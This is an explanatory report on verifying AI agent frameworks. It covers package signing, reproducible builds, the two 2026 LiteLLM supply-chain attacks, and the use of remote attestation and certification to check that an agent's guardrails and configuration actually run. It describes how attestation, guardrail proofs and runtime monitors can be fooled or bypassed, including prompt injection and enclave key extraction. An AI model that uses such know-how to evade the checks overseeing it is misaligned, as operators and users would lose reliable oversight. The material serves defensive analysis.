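A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and changing a single byte gives a completely different hash. To sign a package, a publisher applies a private key to the package's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those bytes. If nobody has stolen the private key, the signature shows who published the package, but not what went into it.

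Sigstore, a free public signing service, lets publishers sign packages without keeping a key for years. The signer proves their identity through a provider such as GitHub and receives a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity for a few minutes. They use the key once and discard it, and the signature is recorded in a public log. The log's operators cannot alter an old entry unnoticed, because the entries are hashed in pairs, the results are hashed in pairs, and so on up to a single hash, which any alteration would change. Proving that a log of n entries contains a given one takes about log₂ n hashes, or 30 for a billion entries. A thief can still sign malware in the owner's name, but the owner can find the false signature by checking the log.

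A provenance record is a signed statement of which source, build system and steps produced a package. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification, grades these records. SLSA's *Build* sets out four levels:

| Level | Requirement | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | Nothing |
| L1 | A record of how the package was built | Mistakes |
| L2 | A signed record from a hosted build platform | Tampering after the build |
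| L3 | A hardened build platform | Tampering during the build |

Even at L3, the record shows only that the build platform ran the build as instructed, so malware can have an accurate build record too. Version 1.2 of SLSA adds a separate set of levels for how a project controls changes to its source.

PyPI and npm, the main public registries for Python and JavaScript packages, also offer trusted publishing, which replaces the password-like token that a project typically stores for uploads. The maintainers register one workflow in one repository as the publisher, and the registry gives that workflow a credential that soon expires. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that a thief has to use a short-lived token immediately but can use a long-lived one long after stealing it. In the same month as the LiteLLM attack, attackers published malicious versions of axios, a popular JavaScript library,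 apparently with a leaked long-lived token. The axios project had an open proposal to adopt trusted publishing, according to Willison (2026).

A reproducible build is the most direct check. An outsider repeats the build and tests whether

hash(build(source, instructions)) = hash(published package)

If the hashes match, the package came from that source, whatever happened on the maker's build machine. Several rebuilders make the evidence stronger. If each of three had an independent 5 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance that all three were compromised would be 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. But rebuilders are rarely fully independent, so Thompson's problem can recur. Three who download the same compromised compiler will all produce the same bad package.

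### Why two builds of the same source differ

Most software needs some work before its builds are reproducible. Many tools write the current time into the files they create, so two builds a minute apart have different hashes. Some process files in whatever order the operating system lists them, which varies between machines. Others include the name of the folder where the build ran. If a build uses the latest version of a library, rebuilding a day later may bring in different code.

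Developers can fix each of these. Many build tools accept a fixed date, usually that of the last source change, through a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. The build script can sort its file lists and use a standard folder name. A lock file records the exact version and hash of every library, and a container image identified by its hash gives everyone the same compiler and tools. Rebuilders do not have the maker's private key, so they have to remove any code signature inside the finished program before comparing the rest.

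PyPI warns that `pip freeze` does not make a proper lock file, because it records package names and versions but no hashes. Hashes matter for security as well as reproducibility, since users can check them to detect whether someone has replaced a package's contents without changing its version number.

### Google's independent rebuilds

Google's OSS Rebuild project rebuilds other people's packages without their involvement. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) announced provenance records for thousands of Python, JavaScript and Rust packages at SLSA Build Level 3. In a 2026 conference talk, Suozzo added Ruby and Debian packages to the list. OSS Rebuild currently covers only the most popular packages in each collection.

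The software works out how a package was probably built, repeats the build and compares the result with the published version. Before comparing, it removes differences that should not matter, such as how an archive was compressed (Willison, 2025). If the two versions match, Google publishes the outcome and the build instructions so others can repeat the process.

OSS Rebuild uses a weaker test than comparing every byte. When a build does not reproduce exactly, the project tries to determine whether the differences leave the meaning unchanged (Wheeler, 2025, *Google's "OSS Rebuild"*). A mistake in that judgement could hide an attack. But requiring identical bytes would exclude many harmless packages whose makers have never tried to make their builds reproducible, so the compromise seems reasonable. A missing record is weak evidence of trouble, because the package may be unpopular or hard to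 build.

### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a vulnerability scanner that LiteLLM ran in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and packages its code. Attackers known as TeamPCP had stolen an access token from the Trivy project through a misconfigured workflow, according to Akamai. On 19 March they used the token to push malicious code to 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub Action, a component that other projects run in their pipelines. They also published a malicious release of Trivy itself.

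LiteLLM's pipeline always installed the newest Trivy without checking its hash, as JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim* describes, so it automatically downloaded the malicious release. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* reports that the attackers then took LiteLLM's PyPI publishing token from the build machine.

At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, the attackers bypassed LiteLLM's release process and uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to the PyPI registry, followed soon after by 1.82.8. Both versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python loads every time it starts, so the malware ran even in programs that never used LiteLLM.

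A bug in that file exposed the attack. The file started a new Python process, which loaded the file again and started another, until one developer's computer ran out of memory. He traced the problem to LiteLLM and published his findings. Without the bug, the discovery might have taken much longer.

PyPI and LiteLLM disagree about how long the packages were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible, partly because PyPI runs the registry and partly because it fits the downloads. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, and LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute:

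119,000 / 152 minutes ≈ 780 a minute

119,000 / 40 minutes ≈ 2,980 a minute

The lower rate is 46 per cent of normal traffic, which is plausible if a little under half of installations request the newest version. The higher rate would be 75 per cent above LiteLLM's normal traffic. The number of affected machines is unknown because one machine can download a package many times and some downloads go to mirrors that never run it. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, August 2026) reports that the releases may also have exposed credentials from hundreds of thousands of automated pipelines.

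### Which check would have caught it

Trusted publishing could have prevented the attack before the upload, because the pipeline would have held no long-lived token to steal. But the pipeline would have had to run the scanner in a separate job from the publishing step, because a poisoned scanner in the same job might have been able to request a short-lived credential. LiteLLM has since adopted trusted publishing and, according to its *v1.83.0*, rebuilt its pipeline with isolated environments.

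A provenance check could have stopped the malicious versions at installation, before any of their code ran. The attackers had bypassed the release process, so they had no provenance record from it to attach. But the check works only if the project normally supplies these records and the user's installer rejects packages without them. After the attack, LiteLLM was still only planning to add SLSA provenance.

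PyPI accepted the uploads because the token was valid, even though it had been stolen. If LiteLLM had also signed its releases with a key kept off the build machine that held the token, the uploads would have lacked that signature, but few people would have noticed unless their installer required it.

Willison notes that the malicious versions had no accompanying release on GitHub, so anyone trying to rebuild them independently would have found no matching source. However, a rebuilder can start only after a package is published. Rebuilding could have shortened the two and a half hours of exposure, but it would have protected everyone only if installers had waited for the result. LiteLLM later compared 20 earlier PyPI releases with their source and found that all of them matched.

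Users could also have avoided this attack with a "dependency cooldown", which PyPI recommends. This setting makes an installer ignore packages less than, say, three days old. It also delays urgent security fixes unless the user makes an exception, and it relies on somebody finding the malware in the meantime. If everybody had waited three days, nobody's computer would have crashed on the first day, and researchers who scan new packages would have had to find the malware.

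### The October attack through the official pipeline

LiteLLM improved its defences considerably after March. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (Park, 2026) lists a separate repository for releases, trusted publishing and signed Docker images, which package the software with what it needs to run. A malicious version, 1.107.0, still came out on 21 October, and this time LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published it.

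*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to 27 May, when someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal system for running agents. LiteLLM removed the file but did not revoke the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the system and took a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole account. The attacker then used that token to steal more tokens from two engineers.

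The attacker then tried to make the release pipeline fetch its source from a malicious repository. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the change at first, so the attacker used the owner's token to switch them off. Publishing a release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to speed up releases. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the device requirement anyway.

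The package stayed on PyPI for about an hour and 45 minutes. The security company Wiz estimated that it was downloaded about 49,000 times (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). The malware collected the stored credentials of AI tools including Claude, Codex and Gemini, along with the usual passwords and keys.

The same checks would have performed very differently in the two attacks:

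| Check | March: direct upload | October: official pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's signature | Missing, if users had expected one | Valid |
| Trusted publishing | No long-lived token to steal | Worked normally and published the malware |
| Provenance record | Missing, if users had expected one | Genuine, and useful only if it named the attacker's repository |
| Independent rebuild | No matching source to build | Different package |

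The October attack shows that a thief with enough access to change the publishing workflow or what it builds can publish a malicious package without an upload token, even under trusted publishing. Mozilla.ai, which publishes any-llm, a rival to LiteLLM, therefore overstated the protection when it wrote after the March attack that under trusted publishing "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package".

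Comparing the package with its source exposed the attack. On the day of the release, Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the package's source files did not match the public version labelled 1.107.0. They were closest to a later public version, with five files edited. One of these contained a line found in no public version of LiteLLM, `data = "cook"`, which made the build tool include a folder of malware.

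The other four edits were harmless and also appeared in legitimate LiteLLM releases. An automatic check for an exact match between package and source would therefore have raised an alarm at every release, and people would probably have learned to ignore it. A mismatch is a useful warning only if a project's ordinary releases are reproducible.

With the owner's token, the attacker could instead have added the malicious code to LiteLLM's public source. Even a perfect rebuild would then have produced the same hash, and only someone reading the new code could have caught the attack. Source audits and rebuilds are therefore most useful together.

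### What frameworks publish

Framework makers differ in their practices. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's public release workflow for Codex CLI signed the Linux binaries through Sigstore and uploaded the npm package by trusted publishing, which normally adds a provenance record. Google also publishes the source of Gemini CLI. Claude Code is closed source, but Anthropic's installation guide included a hash for each release and described code signatures on the macOS and Windows versions. Neither OpenAI's workflow nor Anthropic's guide included a promise that outsiders could reproduce the build byte for byte.

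Among the libraries that connect programs to models, any-llm publishes only through trusted publishing, and none of its maintainers holds a PyPI token. LiteLLM has published its source and signed its Docker images since the March attack. On 15 November it replaced its stored signing key with Sigstore's temporary keys. These are harder to steal, but they would not have prevented the October attack, in which the official pipeline did the signing.

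Users can run `npm audit signatures` to verify the registry signatures and provenance records of installed JavaScript packages, and PyPI displays the provenance of individual files where it exists. Users still have to decide which repository and workflow to expect in a provenance record, because an attacker can supply a valid record from their own repository.

### Closed clients

Outsiders cannot rebuild a closed client such as Claude Code because they do not have the source. The maker's signature shows that the program came from the maker unaltered. If an attacker controls the maker's release system, as in the October attack on LiteLLM, the signature will still be valid and users will have nothing to compare the program with.

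The maker could let an independent laboratory confidentially repeat the build and publish the resulting hash. Customers would have to trust the laboratory, but that is better than relying on the maker alone. The laboratory would need to do this for every release.

A maker could also enter the hash of every release in a public log and program the client to reject any update whose hash is not listed. This would make it hard to secretly send one customer a special malicious version, because that version's hash would have to appear in the log, though the log would not reveal what the program does. A firm with many machines can get part of this protection now by comparing the hashes of its copies with those of other firms.

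### Plug-ins and skills fetched at run time

A hash of the framework covers only what was in the package. Many frameworks later download plug-ins, tool connectors and skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that teach an agent a task. Some connectors start with a command that fetches the newest version from npm or PyPI, so a user who has verified the framework could still run new code from an unknown author. LiteLLM's list of people who might have been affected in March includes users who never chose to install it, because an agent framework or connector installed it as a dependency.

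Skills are often easier to compare with their published source than compiled programs are, because many are plain text. They need no build, so the installed files should be identical to the published ones. The framework could record a hash of each skill when the user approves it and prompt the user again if the hash changes. Checking version labels is not enough, since the attackers in March moved Trivy's existing labels to malicious code. A matching hash shows only that the skill has not changed since approval, and it may have contained hostile instructions from the start.

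A skill can also tell the agent to read a web page and follow the instructions there, which can change without changing the skill's hash. To prevent this, the framework would have to block the download or treat the page as untrusted material. A remote tool server is even harder to check because its code never reaches the user's machine, so the user has no file to hash. Checking it requires evidence from the server about what it is running, such as remote attestation.

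## Remote attestation of a running agent

A shop that receives an order from a stranger's agent may want to know whether the agent asks its user before paying. Unlike a user who has installed the agent, the shop has no package to hash and compare with a rebuild, so it needs evidence that the agent's operator cannot make up. Remote attestation gets this evidence from the hardware. The agent's machine signs a report of the software it has loaded, and the shop checks the signature.

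Users whose agent runs on a supplier's server are in the same position as the shop. They could encrypt their secret files and release the key only to a machine whose attestation report shows the right framework and deny rules. This check addresses the fourth condition of the secret-files promise, that the package and its configuration are what runs.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), an architecture published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet. RATS has three main roles. The attester, here the machine running the agent, produces evidence about itself. The verifier compares the evidence with a policy and issues a verdict. The relying party, here the shop, uses the verdict to decide what to allow. The shop can act as its own verifier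 or pay a specialist to do it.

The verifier relies on two other parties. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the machine's signing key, and a reference value provider supplies the list of approved measurements. If either is wrong or dishonest, the verifier's verdict cannot be trusted.

The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes. The agent can send it to the shop, which forwards it to the verifier, much as an employer runs a background check. Or the agent can send it directly to the verifier and get a signed verdict to show to many shops, like a passport. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a report of outdated firmware helps attackers choose their method, and a passport reveals less about the machine. But the machine may have changed since the verifier issued the passport.

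### Enclaves and measurements

An enclave is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system and the cloud provider's administrators. In many designs the processor also encrypts the enclave's memory. Intel's SGX can protect a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. When the enclave starts, the platform hashes what it loads. The result is the measurement:

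M = H(code ‖ configuration)

The symbol ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. Changing one character of either gives a different M.

Many laptops and servers also have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps a running record of the start-up process. Each component measures the next one before starting it, and the TPM combines the new hash with the value already in a register:

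new value = H(old value ‖ H(component))

The final value depends on every component and on their order. Unlike an enclave, a TPM does not hide a running program from the operating system. But *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the consumer version of SGX has been discontinued, so a coding agent on an ordinary laptop will usually have only the TPM. Most designs for agents instead assume a server.

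### The protocol and what each field prevents

Suppose the shop does its own verifying. The exchange then has five steps:

1. The shop picks a new random number n and sends it to the agent.
2. Inside the enclave, the framework creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key there and passes n and a hash of the public key K to the hardware.
3. The hardware adds M, signs all three values and returns the report: Sign(M, n, H(K)).
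4. The shop checks that the signature leads back through a chain of certificates to the chip maker, that n is the number it sent, and that M is on its list of approved measurements.
5. If everything matches, the shop uses K to set up an encrypted connection that only the enclave can read.

Each part of the report blocks a different trick by a dishonest operator:

| Part | What the operator could do without it |
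|---|---|
| Certified signature | Write a false report by hand |
| M | Run an altered framework on genuine hardware |
| n | Save a report from the approved framework, switch to another one and send the old report |
| H(K) | Get a fresh report from an honest enclave and send it on behalf of a different program |

If n has 128 bits and an operator has saved a billion old reports, the chance that one of them contains the right n is about 10⁹ / 2¹²⁸, or 3 in 10³⁰. Even with a fresh n, the measurement M may be old, because the hardware may have taken it when the enclave started, weeks earlier, and signed it only now. M may be unchanged even if an attacker has since taken over the program through a flaw in its code.

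Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested a similar protocol for records of an agent's actions. The signed report covered the nonce n, a hash of the action's recorded outcome, and a register containing a stand-in for the model's hash. The verifier accepted a genuine report. It detected a swapped model because the register no longer matched, rejected an old report because n was wrong, and rejected a forged outcome because its hash differed from the signed one. The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) was a software emulator, so the experiment confirms the logic of the checks but did not test any hardware.

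### A changed system prompt

Suppose a company operates a shopping agent whose system prompt, the standing instructions that the framework sends to the model, includes the line "Ask the customer before paying more than 50 euros". The company later changes it to "Never ask the customer before paying". The code stays the same. Whether the shop can detect the change depends on what the company included in the measurement (the hashes here are invented and shortened):

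| | Prompt inside the measurement | Prompt outside |
|---|---|---|
| Input to the hash | Code, settings, prompt | Code, settings |
| Approved M | 4f2a | 91c7 |
| M after the change | d80b | 91c7 |
| Signature and n | Valid | Valid |
| M on the approved list | No | Yes |
| Result | The shop refuses the order | The shop accepts the order |

In the right-hand column, every check works as designed, yet the shop still deals with an agent that never asks. A relying party therefore has to know what M covers. For the promise about secret files, M would have to cover the permission rules and any add-on that can override them, such as a Claude Code mod.

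Including the whole prompt in M is often impractical because frameworks add the date, the user's preferences and notes from earlier sessions. Almost every user would have a different M, and no shop could keep a list of approved values. It is easier to put the 50-euro limit in a policy engine and measure the engine and its rules. The limit then holds even if the model does not follow its prompt.

### Vouching for private code

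M reveals almost nothing about the code behind it, so a maker can have code checked without publishing it. An auditor examines the source in confidence, builds the package, computes M, and signs a statement of what the audit covered and found. The shop then has two signed documents:

auditor: Sign(M, scope, findings, date)

hardware: Sign(M, n, H(K))

If the two values of M match, the machine loaded the code the auditor examined. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies the same idea to private AI systems that help assess grant applications. According to the paper, the strength of the evidence depends on the type of enclave, how current the list of approved values is, and trust in the hardware vendor's infrastructure.

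The auditor has to compute M independently, because a maker that supplies both the source and M could show the auditor clean code and the hash of a different program. The shop also has to read the audit's scope, because a matching hash provides no assurance about the tool connectors if the audit left them out.

This work is still needed when the source is published, because the hardware measures the built package, and M cannot be worked out from source files alone. If the build is reproducible, anyone can compute the M that a machine running the published code should report. Otherwise, the shop has to trust the maker's claim that a certain M belongs to that code, or find an auditor who did the build.

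### Proof-of-Guardrail

A company that offers an agent as an online service may claim to run a safety filter and then skip it to save money. Jin, Duan and colleagues built a system that lets users check such a claim while the company keeps its agent private (*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, 2026). They tested it with OpenClaw on AWS Nitro Enclaves.

The enclave holds a small Linux system, OpenClaw, the filter (or "guardrail") and a local server that passes requests to the model. OpenClaw can reach a model only through this server, which applies the guardrail to inputs, tool calls and outputs. AWS's platform measures this package when it starts. The developer's private material, such as the system prompt, is loaded afterwards and is not part of M. For each answer r to a user's input x, the enclave requests a signed report containing M and

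d = H(x, r)

The user computes the expected M from the published code, compares it with the reported M, and checks that d matches the conversation. If both match, the published program handled the exchange. Because M doesn't cover the prompt, the developer can change the agent's instructions freely, as long as its answers still go through the guardrail. This is the case shown in the right-hand column of the shopping example.

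Jin and colleagues simulated three kinds of cheating. The checks caught a changed line of guardrail code in all ten trials, a changed byte in the report in all 100, and a changed answer in all 100. Working hashes and signatures should catch every such change, so these trials mainly show that the implementation has no obvious mistakes.

Running inside the enclave made the guardrails and the agent's answers 25 to 38 per cent slower. An average answer to one set of questions took 2.8 seconds instead of 2.1, and a fact-checking guardrail took 20 seconds instead of 16. Creating an attestation report added about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. The enclave machine cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a typical machine that could run OpenClaw. Most of the difference is due to the enclave machine's much larger memory, so a developer who already needs a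 large machine would pay much less extra.

In a demonstration, a Telegram user asked the agent whether to put $20,000 of savings into a new crypto token. The agent advised against it and offered a report. In this version d covers only the answer, so the report cannot show which question the agent was answering. This would matter a great deal if the answer were just "yes", but it hardly matters when the answer repeats the question.

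The researchers warn against treating the proof as evidence of safety, for several reasons:

- The guardrail makes mistakes. Llama Guard 3, the content filter they tested, caught only 54 per cent of unsafe content, and 41 per cent of what it flagged was safe.
- The guardrail's code is public, so a malicious developer can study it and craft an agent whose harmful answers get through.
- The private part of the agent could attack the guardrail from inside the enclave if a flaw lets it run commands there. The researchers suggest limiting this part to text that cannot be executed.
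- The enclave calls outside services. The agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran elsewhere, and so did Llama Guard itself.

Relying on an external service for the guardrail weakens the central claim somewhat. The attestation report shows that the enclave's code was written to send each message to a service offering Llama Guard and to act on the reply. Encryption and a certificate check can show that the genuine service answered, but the user still has to trust that service to run the right model. A guardrail made of fixed rules, such as Cedar policies, could avoid this problem by running entirely inside the enclave.

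Jin and colleagues recommend that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers good practice. This is sensible because most users cannot judge a guardrail from its code, but it requires someone to maintain a trustworthy list of those guardrails.

### Putting the model inside

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, a system that moves the model into the protected area as well. It combines AMD's SEV-SNP with Nvidia graphics processors that have similar protections. The signed report contains the user's random number, a hash of the graphics processor's own report, and a hash of the public key. After each task, Omega also returns measurements of the model, the agent's data, the policy, the input and the result.

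Omega runs many agents in one protected virtual machine because starting a separate one for each agent took about 18 seconds. Measuring everything for every task would also be slow, so Omega measures the shared parts once and adds measurements only for what has changed. Its policy engine has higher privileges than the agents, so a hijacked agent should not be able to alter it.

A user of Omega does not have to trust a separate model provider to run the right model. But the operator needs a copy of the model's weights, which rules out the leading closed models unless their makers run such a system themselves. External tools run outside the system. Bodea and colleagues also exclude physical attacks from their guarantees.

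### Adding identity or behaviour

A shop may also want to know who is responsible for an agent. M does not include the operator's name, so two companies running the same framework with the same settings would have the same measurement. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) uses certificates to identify the operator. Each organisation certifies its own agents' keys and lists the approved model, tools and prompt hash in a signed token. With every request, the agent's host sends a signed report of what is running, and the receiving organisation compares it with the token.

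They simulated eight organisations and ran 14 kinds of attack on five models. Checking who sent a request did nothing about a swapped model, because the agent's key stayed the same. When the system also checked the configuration, the share of attempts it stopped changed as follows:

| Attack | Before the configuration check | After |
|---|---|---|
| Different model swapped in | 0% | 100% |
| Tool replaced | 81% | 100% |
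| System prompt replaced | 27% | 100% |
| Prompt injection | 52% | 52% |

Without the check, attacks failed only when the model happened to refuse. The check made no difference to prompt injection, because the hostile text arrives in the data and leaves the approved prompt unchanged.

The 100 per cent figures would not hold if the host were dishonest. In the experiments the comparisons ran inside one trusted program, and in the released software the report comes from the caller's own machine. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that a compromised host can falsify the report. ATI is therefore useful between organisations that trust each other's administrators but worry about an outsider altering an agent. If the operator may be dishonest, Proof-of-Guardrail gives stronger evidence because AWS's platform signs the report, though that evidence covers less. The two could be combined by having the enclave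 sign ATI's list of model, tools and prompt.

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that checks what an agent does after it has started. AEGIS is designed for supercomputers that many research groups share. It gives each agent a profile of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes, and records the agent's requests to the operating system. About once a second it sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which can slow, suspend or end the job. This can catch a hijacked agent even when its approved code and prompt are unchanged. AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that the researchers implemented, typically in under a second. In one test, the permission profiles alone caught 75 per cent of attacks, and adding known attack patterns raised this to 100 per cent.

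A small secret file can leave a machine in much less than a second, so AEGIS could limit a leak but could not guarantee that the promise about secret files is kept. AEGIS also assumes that the defender controls the cluster, so a shop would have to trust the stranger's administrators to run the monitor, or ask for a hardware report showing that they are running it.

### An accurate report about a bad agent

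A matching M provides only as much assurance as the review that put it on the approved list. If a company had loaded one of the malicious LiteLLM releases into an enclave, the hardware would have measured and signed it correctly, and the enclave would have hidden the malware's activity from the cloud provider.

Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *AI Identity* that a model can give different outputs for the same input, so verifying what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. This is less of a problem for a policy engine, which gives predictable answers, than for the model it supervises.

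Remote attestation cannot show that data from outside the enclave is accurate. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a weather report. Trusted hardware can show that the report came from a particular website, but not whether it is raining. Likewise, even if a shop learns that an agent queried a price-comparison service, the service may have returned false prices or hidden instructions.

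The relying party also has to trust the company that signs the report, which is Intel or AMD for their own enclaves and AWS for Nitro. Anyone who obtains the signing keys, at the factory or later, can produce reports for software that never ran. Sokolov concludes that hardware evidence changes whom the relying party has to trust but doesn't remove the need for trust. For most organizations this is probably still an improvement, because a large chip maker has more to lose from a false report than an unknown agent developer does.

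### Attacks on the hardware

Since 2025, researchers have shown that people with physical access to a server can extract such keys. WireTap and Battering RAM worked against machines with older DDR4 memory. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, extends the WireTap attack to the newer DDR5. According to SecurityWeek (2025), it affects Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP and also breaks remote attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, so Omega's hardware is vulnerable to it. All three attacks use a small device placed between the memory and the motherboard. They work because current server enclaves encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way each time, which leaves patterns that an observer can use. Sakurai says a real fix requires changes to the processor and does not expect one soon.

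The vendors consider such attacks out of scope for their products. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD has no plans to provide mitigations, and that nobody has found evidence of TEE.fail being used in real attacks. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintains the company's earlier position. The security writer Bruce Schneier objects in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that people with physical access are exactly who a secure enclave is supposed to keep out.

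Who is right depends on where the agent runs. If its developer rents a machine in a large data centre, the developer cannot touch the memory, and the report is still good evidence unless someone at the data centre helps. If the developer owns the server, the developer is the person with physical access. A shop that accepts a report from any genuine chip has no way of telling these cases apart, and one stolen key is enough to forge a report about any software. Suppose the shop accepts a million machines, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance that somebody has extracted its key. The chance that at least one forger exists is

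1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent

Sakurai proposes that data-centre owners sign a certificate for each processor's unique identifier. The shop would then accept only machines that belong to an owner it trusts. A key extracted from the attacker's own server would not help, because the chip maker's certificate ties the key to that server's processor identifier, which no trusted owner has signed. In tests the extra check took about five milliseconds.

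Chip makers offer similar schemes for their own products. AMD has one for cloud providers. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft standard, describes Intel's scheme, which ties a machine to a named owner. All of these schemes again require some trust in the data centre's owner, although one of the original attractions of enclaves was that customers would not need it.

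Physical security does not stop every attack either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the root secret behind the signing keys of AMD's EPYC Milan, an older server processor. An ownership certificate would still exclude an attacker's private server, but it would not reveal that someone had compromised a machine inside the data centre this way. A cautious verifier should therefore also check the processor model and reject any with known attacks of this kind.

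## What certification schemes examine and what a certificate says

Few buyers will repeat a build or verify a hardware report themselves. Purchasing departments usually ask instead for a certificate, which is an outside body's confirmation that a company or product meets a published set of requirements. Certificates are easy to file and compare, but their value depends on what the outside body examined. For an agent framework, it matters most whether anyone read the code or attacked the running product.

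### Certificates about a company

Many software buyers ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a service company's security controls. A Type I report covers whether the controls are well designed on a given date, and a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. If a company states that a second engineer approves every change to its software, the accountant checks a sample of changes for recorded approvals, but does not have to read the code or judge whether it is secure. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker approved the malicious release with a stolen token, so the record of approval would have looked complete.

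ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 are international standards for how an organisation manages information security and AI respectively. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes ISO 42001 as covering policies, governance structures and management processes across a whole company. The audit firm Sensiba points out that the standard does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. This gap is real, though Sensiba and Schellman, Sigman's employer, have a reason to stress it because they also sell audits against a rival kind of standard.

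These documents are still somewhat relevant to the promise that no file marked secret leaves the machine. A maker that controls who can publish a release is less likely to ship a tampered package, and a SOC 2 report can provide evidence of that control. But a company could have all three documents and still sell a framework whose deny rule doesn't block a Python script that opens the file.

### How a company gets an AIUC-1 certificate

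AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also insures agents. The certificate applies to named agents rather than a whole company. The fullest public account of the scheme is *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, AIUC's July 2026 response to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. AIUC attached the standard's requirements and controls to the response.

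The company and its assessors first decide which agents to include. According to Sigman, the rest typically takes four to eight weeks:

1. AIUC compares the company's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard and identifies gaps.
2. AIUC works with the company to close the gaps.
3. AIUC tests the agent against realistic attacks, looking for problems such as prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool calls.
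4. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms to the standard.

According to Sensiba, the auditor's report then goes to AIUC, which issues the certificate. AIUC therefore helps a company prepare, tests its agent and decides whether to certify it, which creates a conflict of interest. To keep the certificate, the company needs new tests at least every quarter and a full audit every year.

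The auditor named on a certificate may not have tried to break into the product. Schellman says it handles audit evidence collection, reporting and guidance on certification, while AIUC does the technical testing. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI offers what it calls an operational controls audit, which covers governance, policies, processes and controls.

### The requirements as of July 2026

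The release of 15 July 2026 contains 51 live requirements in six domains:

| Domain | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach, based on its task and user |
| Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authorised scope |
| Safety | 12 | Have outsiders test for harmful outputs every three months |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls |
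| Accountability | 15 | Name a person who approves each important kind of change |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks |

AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so any count of its requirements needs a date. The software vendor Aguardic counted 49 active requirements after a merger in the first quarter of 2026, seven of them on data and privacy. The July release has an eighth in that domain, on leaked credentials. The other new requirement is probably the one on the security of agent-written code, since it comes last in its domain and also suits coding agents. A week after the July release, Lovable (2026), which makes an agent that builds apps from a conversation, announced that it was the first coding agent platform to earn the certificate.

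Under each requirement, AIUC lists things a company "should" do and others it "may" do. Most of these come with several examples, so the company can choose its method. AIUC describes at least five requirements as optional, including human review of high-risk outputs and a means for users to pause or stop the agent. An agent could therefore earn a certificate without anyone assessing how its user can stop it.

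About 15 of the 51 requirements mainly call for policies, plans or records. Six call for regular third-party tests, which cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, risks specific to the customer, invented facts and tool calls. The tool-call test is the most relevant to a framework. In it, testers try to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, obtain restricted information or make decisions beyond its remit.

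AIUC shows how the evidence fits together using the example of an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. The company being assessed supplies the settings that limit which tools the agent can use and how much it can spend, along with records of past tool calls. Testers then try to obtain a refund that the agent should refuse. The final report gives the pass criteria, the testers' findings, the company's fixes, the retest result and the remaining risk. Readers can trace the rule to the test, which is more useful than a statement that the company "manages risk".

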